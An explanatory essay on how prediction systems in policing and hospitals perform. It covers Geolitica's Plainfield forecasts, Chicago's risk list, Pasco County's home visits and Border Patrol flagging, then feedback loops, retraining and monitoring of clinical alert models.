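The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that Geolitica made between February and December 2018 for Plainfield, a New Jersey city of 54,000 people. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift, a positive predictive value (PPV) of under 0.5%. The PPV was 0.6% for robbery and serious assault, and 0.1% for burglary. Plainfield suited the check because its officers hardly ever went to the predicted locations, so patrols can't have prevented many of the predicted crimes.

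The low PPV is less damning than it looks. The software produced 80 boxes a day in a city with about one such crime a day, so even perfect placement would have put a crime in only about 1 box in 70. A fairer measure compares the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes with the share of land the boxes covered. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so by a rough calculation the robbery and assault boxes covered 2% of the city at any moment and contained 14% of those crimes, while the burglary boxes covered 3% and contained 7%. The Markup's verdict that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" seems fair for burglary but harsh for robbery and assault. In Southwest Los Angeles, the boxes' share of crime was 3.5 times their share of the land, a ratio between Plainfield's two.

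The stronger criticism is that nobody could do anything useful with 80 boxes a day. The Markup asked 37 other departments whether any arrest had followed directly from a prediction, and none could name one. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. Kent Police gave up PredPol in 2018, when a senior officer said it predicted well but it was harder to show that it reduced crime. Los Angeles dropped it in 2020, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

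Maps can also lead to responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis that combined crime with land use found that many serious assaults happened in vacant lots. Local groups turned some lots into well-lit green spaces, which residents could use even if the forecast was wrong, and a housing organisation used the results to decide where to build.

### Chicago's list

In a 2016 study, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood also evaluated the first version of Chicago's list. They matched the 426 people on it with similar people who weren't. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, so the police's use of the list doesn't seem to have protected them. But they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

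The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. The people on it may also have been more involved in violence than the comparison group in ways that the matching missed. If the first explanation is right, the list itself caused some of the later arrests, and anyone who judged it by those arrests would have thought it accurate.

The list gave some information about who would be killed, but it was nearly useless for predicting individual deaths. In the following year, 3 of the 426 people on it were victims of homicide. That rate, 0.7%, was almost 50 times the city's, though it rests on three deaths. The city had 405 homicides, so the list missed more than 99% of the victims, and more than 99% of the people on it weren't killed. Chicago stopped using the scores in 2019. The city's inspector general later criticised them as unreliable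 and objected that they could count arrests that hadn't led to convictions.

### Pasco County's home visits

In 2020, the *Tampa Bay Times* found that Pasco's programme had targeted almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about four months, and also looked for him at his gym and his mother's workplace. They acknowledged that he was keeping out of trouble, but said they had to keep checking because he was on the list.

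Deputies fined some families over uncut grass or missing house numbers. A former deputy described his orders as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." The sheriff credited the programme with reducing property crime, but the newspaper found that property crime had fallen about as much in neighbouring areas.

Four residents sued in 2021. The sheriff's office ended the programme, and in a December 2024 settlement it admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights and paid $105,000. Nobody had tested the visits in a trial, so after more than a decade there was no good evidence that they had prevented any crime.

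### Drivers whom the Border Patrol flags

The newest US example is a federal system that monitors drivers. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, report that the agency collects licence plate readings from cameras across the country. An algorithm flags vehicles by where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Agents then ask local police to find a reason to stop the driver, such as a dangling air freshener. The system is meant to detect crimes already under way rather than predict future ones, but it is always on and sends officers to people who have done nothing visibly wrong.

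In 2022, deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott after a business trip that included a night at a hotel 80 miles from the border. They held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. One deputy said, "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". A former agent claimed an 85% success rate for the patterns he had learned to spot, while another official knew of no successful stop based on license plate patterns alone. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without a count of all the stops.

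In September, Cox (2026) revealed units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington state and Texas in *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media. One of the teams had flagged Kyle Olson as he drove across Montana in May. A state officer told him he had been stopped for an obstructed licence plate, then charged him with driving under the influence. The authorities later added a charge over marijuana in his car. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, an agent had cited Olson's criminal history and "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

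Police found drugs when they stopped Olson, so the agency could count the alert as correct. But he learned about the financial analysis only because prosecutors had to hand over documents in his criminal case. A driver whom police search and release gets no such documents, so false alarms are the least likely to be discovered.

The Border Patrol's parent agency says that policy, federal law and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers. It won't describe its targeting criteria. It also won't say how it gets the financial records, a refusal that EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* criticized in October 2026. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that Senator Ed Markey had already asked the agency for details of the plate readers, warning of "unchecked government power".

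### What a false alarm costs someone who has done nothing

Schott lost an hour and his privacy. Luis Barrios, who owns a small trucking company, told Tau and Burke that he spent about $20,000 on legal fees after a Border Patrol tip led police to arrest his driver, who was carrying customers' cash. Prosecutors brought no charges. Some harm may last longer. The Markup cites a study in which Black and Latino boys were more distressed after police stopped them and later behaved worse, so stops intended to prevent crime may sometimes lead to more of it.

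People near a wrongly flagged place can also be harmed. The criminologist David Weisburd reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders and approved of their ideas about modelling crime, but he told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

A patient can usually clear up a false alarm with a second test, such as a reading from a blood pressure cuff after a watch notification. Someone flagged as a future criminal has no such test, because no present fact can prove that he won't commit a crime next year. The police can say that their visits worked if he stays out of trouble, or that the forecast was right if they watch him closely enough to catch him with a little marijuana.

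A driver in Olson's position may not know there is a prediction to dispute. He can argue in court about whether the plate was obstructed, but the judge may never hear about the algorithm. If the driver does learn of it, he can't check the inputs or compare his score with anyone else's.

### What the law allows

The European Union has gone furthest in banning predictions about people. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or assessing their personality. Profiling means automatically judging people from their personal data. The examples in the Act's preamble include nationality, debts, number of children and type of car.

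The word "solely" narrows the ban. Police may use AI to support a human judgement about someone's part in a crime, if that judgement already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen or who will be a victim. Customs officers may use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs will turn up. Systems that combine profiling with other evidence can also be legal, but the Act classes them as high-risk. A list like Pasco's would probably break the ban if AI produced it, but a simple points system may not meet the Act's definition of AI.

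Britain is outside the Act and is developing both kinds of forecast. In 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, which used police and probation data to look for people likely to kill. The ministry said the study was only research and covered only people with convictions. Statewatch said the data-sharing agreement also covered data on victims and details of people's mental health. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for prototypes of a map to forecast where crime will happen in England and Wales. It wants the map running by 2030. The map would combine police records with council and social services data, so it could be used to direct both help and patrols.

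In the US, the rules depend on the city. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020 unless the council approves a system backed by peer-reviewed evidence. Oakland banned it the following year. Roughly two dozen other places require elected officials to approve new police surveillance tools. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) reports that state legislatures and police departments were still working out their rules in June 2026.

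Local rules don't bind the Border Patrol. California and Illinois ban sharing plate data with federal immigration authorities, yet Tau and Burke found that some counties there had looked up plates for the agency. US courts have long given weaker protection to records that people hand to a bank than to papers they keep at home.

### Help and coercion

The same prediction can lead to a job offer or a search of someone's car. Doctors, by comparison, normally act for the patient's own benefit and with her consent.

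| | Hospital alert | Forecast of a place | Forecast of a person, followed by police visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | The patient | Residents and possible victims | Mainly other people |
| Whether those affected can refuse | Usually, once staff propose treatment | No, though a passing patrol may ask nothing of them | No |
| Whether a further check can clear them | Often | Seldom needed, unless officers stop them | Seldom |
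| Randomised trials of acting on it | Several, with mixed results | A few, too small to settle the question | None for Chicago's list or Pasco's visits |

People usually defend coercion by pointing out that shootings also harm people who never consented. That is a good reason to look for ways to prevent shootings, and it would be a stronger argument for police visits if someone had shown that the visits prevent them. In medicine, a treatment that patients can't refuse would need stronger evidence than one they can, but police departments have often started with coercion without testing it.

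Monica Bhatt and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of READI Chicago, which offered 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy to men at high risk of gun violence. An algorithm chose some of the 2,456 men in the trial, and outreach workers or prison and jail staff referred the others. The researchers then randomly chose which men received the offer. Both the algorithm and the referrals found men in real danger, as the comparison group suffered 11 shootings or killings per 100 men within 20 months. Slightly over half of those offered a place started the programme.

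The main outcome, a combined measure of serious violence, didn't improve significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides were 65% lower among the men who took part, though chance could explain that. Among men whom outreach workers had referred, these arrests fell by 79% and the men were 43% less likely to be shot or killed. Both results remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. The gains were largest among referred men whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk, which suggests that a score may work best as a check on the judgement of someone who knows the person. Men whom the algorithm flagged by mistake were offered a job they could turn down.

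## Keeping track of a system that changes its own data

Once staff act on alerts, they can't tell from a patient's record whether she stayed well because the treatment worked or because the alert was false. They would need to know what would have happened to her without the alert, which statisticians call the *counterfactual*. Police have the same difficulty when a patrol finds a quiet street, because the patrol may have deterred a burglar or no burglar may have been coming.

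Running the system silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, avoids the problem only until the system goes live. It also can't fully predict how the live system will behave. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that if staff had seen the alerts, their response would have changed the patients' later readings, and therefore the later alerts.

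### Predictions that erase themselves

If 100 flagged patients each have a 40% risk of the event, 40 would have it without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and halve the risk, so 20 have the event and the observed PPV is 20%. Treatment prevented the event in 20 of the 80 who stay well, and the other 60 would have stayed well without it. The hospital would see the same 20% PPV if the true risk had been 20% from the start, the model had overestimated it as 40%, and the treatment did nothing.

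The bigger problem arises when the developer retrains the model on these records, in which 20% of patients with such readings had the event. If the alert threshold is 30%, the retrained model sends no alert for the next 100 such patients, and 40 of them have the event. Retraining on those records brings the alerts back, and the cycle repeats. If the threshold is 15%, the alerts continue, but the score now gives the risk for patients who will be treated. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will think that risk is 20% when it is 40%.

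Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used the records of 130,000 patients in New York and Boston to simulate how a model's alerts change the data it is retrained on. They trained a model to predict deaths after admission to intensive care and assumed that its alerts saved some of the patients it had correctly flagged. They then changed those patients' recorded outcomes to survival and retrained the model, resetting the threshold each time to catch 90% of deaths. When alerts saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining.

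Those losses are surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when alerts saved 5% of the correctly flagged patients, and only to 41% when they saved half. Much of the initial drop may have come from the simulation's other assumption, that staff would neglect some low-scoring patients and 1% of the patients the model had correctly rated as low-risk would die as a result. If some deaths occur among people who looked healthy, a model needs a much lower threshold to catch 90% of all deaths. The direction of the result is convincing, but a hospital shouldn't expect losses of that size.

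The same simulations suggest that using one model can make patient records less reliable for training another. A model that helps prevent kidney injuries also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, and a mortality model that Vaid and colleagues trained on those records had lower specificity. Two models running at once can interfere more directly, because treating a patient for one predicted problem changes the condition that the other model used to make its prediction. The researchers recommend recalculating every score after a change in treatment.

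Leaving a model alone isn't safe either, because of *drift*, a change in patients, diseases or medical practice that makes a model less accurate. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 1.83 million records in which four models got gradually worse over two and a half years. Retraining can help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Over six years of simulated use, its average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months was no better. But the simulation used past records, so the model's predictions hadn't affected the data. A hospital with a live system may need to retrain because of drift but have only data that the model's predictions have already altered.

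### Predictions that confirm themselves

Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it is. A hospital may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient if a model has already rated her likely to return.

The best-known example comes from policing. Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The researchers then ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for each day of 2011. The formula would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

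Next, they assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

One objection is that survey estimates based on where people live may not show where drug crimes happen. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, replies that the feedback doesn't depend on those estimates. If patrols find extra crime, even data that start out representative will become unrepresentative. That is correct, but the 20% was assumed, not measured. The loop should also be weaker for crimes that victims report, such as burglary.

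*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, compares arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days when officers had the software's map and days when they had an analyst's. The racial mix of people arrested didn't differ significantly. This suggests the software was no more biased than the analysts, but both relied on police records, and the trial wasn't designed to detect a feedback loop that builds up over years.

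#### A model with two neighbourhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, one represented by red balls in an urn and the other by black balls. Each day he draws a ball, puts it back and visits the neighbourhood of that colour. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour.

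If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of his time is equally likely. He could end up spending 90% of his days in one neighbourhood purely because of what he found in the first few weeks. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, he eventually spends all his time in the second neighbourhood, although a split proportional to crime would give it 52%.

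Reports from residents reduce the problem because they come in regardless of where the officer is. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports count as much as the officer's own discoveries, the second neighbourhood gets about 54% of his time, very close to the fair share. This result assumes residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. When the researchers simulated PredPol itself, its forecasts seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

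The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two equally criminal neighbourhoods, they will find 90 crimes there for every 10 in the other. The department drops 90% of the discoveries from the first and 10% from the second, which leaves 9 from each. It keeps all the crimes that residents report. A department can do this without access to the software's code, because the correction changes only the data going in.

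But in this example the department throws away 82 of every 100 discoveries, which makes the forecasts noisier. It also has to know which records came from patrols. Most seriously, the correction adjusts for how often officers visit a place but not for how they behave there. If they search more people in one neighbourhood, its records will still exaggerate its crime. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail if discoveries and reports don't match true crime rates, and there is plenty of evidence that they don't.

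### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its accuracy stays the same or improves. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients whom the model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it could have helped.

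With some invented survival figures, the AUROC goes up.

| Policy | Survivors per 100 with slow tumours | Survivors per 100 with fast tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80 | 50 | 0.66 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 80 | 30 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model looks better because their deaths match its predictions.

Most warning systems direct extra care to people at high risk, and when that care helps, the AUROC usually falls. In the simplest case that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, where nobody got the treatment before the model was introduced, a falling AUROC means that treating high-risk patients helps them and a rising one means that it harms them. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. These results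 assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into only two groups. In a real hospital, the AUROC may also fall because of drift. Even so, they are right that a falling AUROC isn't enough reason to withdraw a system.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model θ. The *performative risk* of θ is its average error on cases from D(θ), and the *performatively optimal* model has the lowest such risk. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average error on cases from D(θ*), so retraining on those cases gives the same model back. A stable model needn't be optimal, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case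 in which repeated retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk. Both definitions concern prediction error, not people's welfare. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% could be stable, because it prompts a mild treatment that lowers her risk to 30%, but she would be better off with full treatment.

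### Ways to monitor a live system

No single measure separates drift from success, so a hospital needs several.

| Method | What it can detect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold some alerts at random | The risk without an alert, and whether alerts help | Some people miss a useful warning |
| Compare with similar wards or patients who get no alerts | A large benefit or harm | Analysts' time, and doubt about other differences between the groups |
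| Record what staff did after each alert | Ignored alerts, and outcomes that treatment may have changed | Staff time, and incomplete entries |
| Count alerts every day | A broken data feed or a sudden change in patients | Very little, but it doesn't measure accuracy |
| Compare predicted and observed events every month | Gradual drift | Little, but successful treatment looks like error |
| Repeat the silent test after each change to the model or to practice | Faults in the new version, or a poor fit with the new practice | Weeks of delay |

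#### Withholding alerts at random

Random withholding is the only method in the table that directly measures what would have happened without the alerts. Suppose the hospital with 100 flagged patients per 1,000 hides one alert in ten. After 5,000 patients, it has hidden 50 alerts and shown 450. If 20 of the 50 patients have the event (40%) and 90 of the 450 do (20%), the model predicted the risk correctly and the alerts halve it. A study of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting such a large effect. But alerts would have prevented about ten of the 20 events among patients whose alerts were hidden. If alerts reduced the risk only from 40% to 36%, the hospital would need to hide about 1,300 alerts, across 130,000 patients, for the same chance of detecting the effect.

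The held-back group can also supply clean data for retraining. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best number to leave unscored is about 10,300, or 2.6%. Those women would get ordinary care, which the researchers estimate would lead to at most a few dozen extra cases of pre-eclampsia, out of about 8,200. If the group were too small, the next version of the score would be less accurate for everyone.

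The comparison group, whose alerts are hidden from staff, has to be chosen in advance. Patients who got a high score but no treatment can't replace this group, because doctors usually had a reason for leaving them untreated. Staff may also learn from the alerts which kinds of patients to worry about and apply that knowledge to patients whose alerts are hidden. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients.

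Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding some scores can be more ethical than withholding none, because if none are withheld, everyone depends on a model that nobody can update properly. This argument is convincing when nobody has shown that the alerts help, ordinary care is good and the event is rarely fatal. It is much weaker if a trial has already shown that the alerts save lives. In that case, a hospital could withhold alerts only for patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, though it would learn nothing about sicker patients.

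#### Monitoring without withholding

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulates a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book an early follow-up appointment for those at high risk. To estimate what would have happened without follow-up, analysts can give extra weight to the patients who didn't get it. If doctors book follow-up for nine in ten patients of a certain kind, each patient who doesn't get it is counted ten times.

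The weighting works only if the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices and doctors leave some patients of every kind without follow-up. There are fewer such patients when doctors act on the model's predictions more consistently.

In the simulations, a method that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a problem that affected all patients, but was sometimes among the slowest when the problem affected only some. The best method checked whether the predicted risks had become too extreme for any group of patients, and it did about as well with ordinary records as with data from randomised treatment. However, an alarm from this method may only mean that the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

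All these corrections need a record of who got treatment. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Akhil Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people predictions affect. But in his team's simulations, giving the model data on which patients had been treated because of an alert, or leaving those patients out of the new training data, restored only part of the lost accuracy.

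Calibration is easier to interpret for patients below the alert threshold, because no alerts change their outcomes. If the model predicts 20 events a month among these patients and 35 happen, either the model has drifted or staff have begun to neglect patients without alerts, and both problems need attention. Missing outcome data can hide either one. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly checks of a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which may have missed patients who were readmitted to other hospitals.

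### Deciding when to stop

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model. Nurses had reported too many alerts. The hospital's committee on clinical AI made the decision, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing without bacterial sepsis, so the usual link between those signs and sepsis had weakened.

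In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The table compares weeks before and after each system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
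| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

A limit on the share of patients with an alert could have prompted a review a week before a limit on the total number. But the share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. The total is a better guide to how much work the alerts create. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the pause helped or harmed patients, but it was reasonable if nurses could no longer respond to the alerts. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Healthcare Purchasing News that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number.

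Michigan could act quickly because a committee already had the authority to switch the alerts off. A hospital should appoint such a committee before launch, include nurses and doctors who receive the alerts, and give someone on duty the power to pause the system at night. The supplier and the manager who bought the system can give evidence, but they shouldn't have the deciding vote.

The hospital should decide when to pause the alerts using signals that staff can see within hours or days, such as a failed data feed, an unexplained jump in alerts or a serious injury after an unnecessary treatment. Pausing on weak evidence is reasonable if staff can go back to an older score or to more frequent checks. Before switching the alerts back on, the hospital should run the system silently on its current patients.

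Withdrawing a system permanently requires evidence about outcomes, because a low PPV may mean that treatment is working. The hospital can set a date by which the comparison between shown and withheld alerts must reveal a benefit, and switch the system off if it doesn't. Without such a date, a system can easily stay in use after the evidence stops supporting it. Chicago's police, for example, kept their risk scores for about three years after the discouraging 2016 evaluation.
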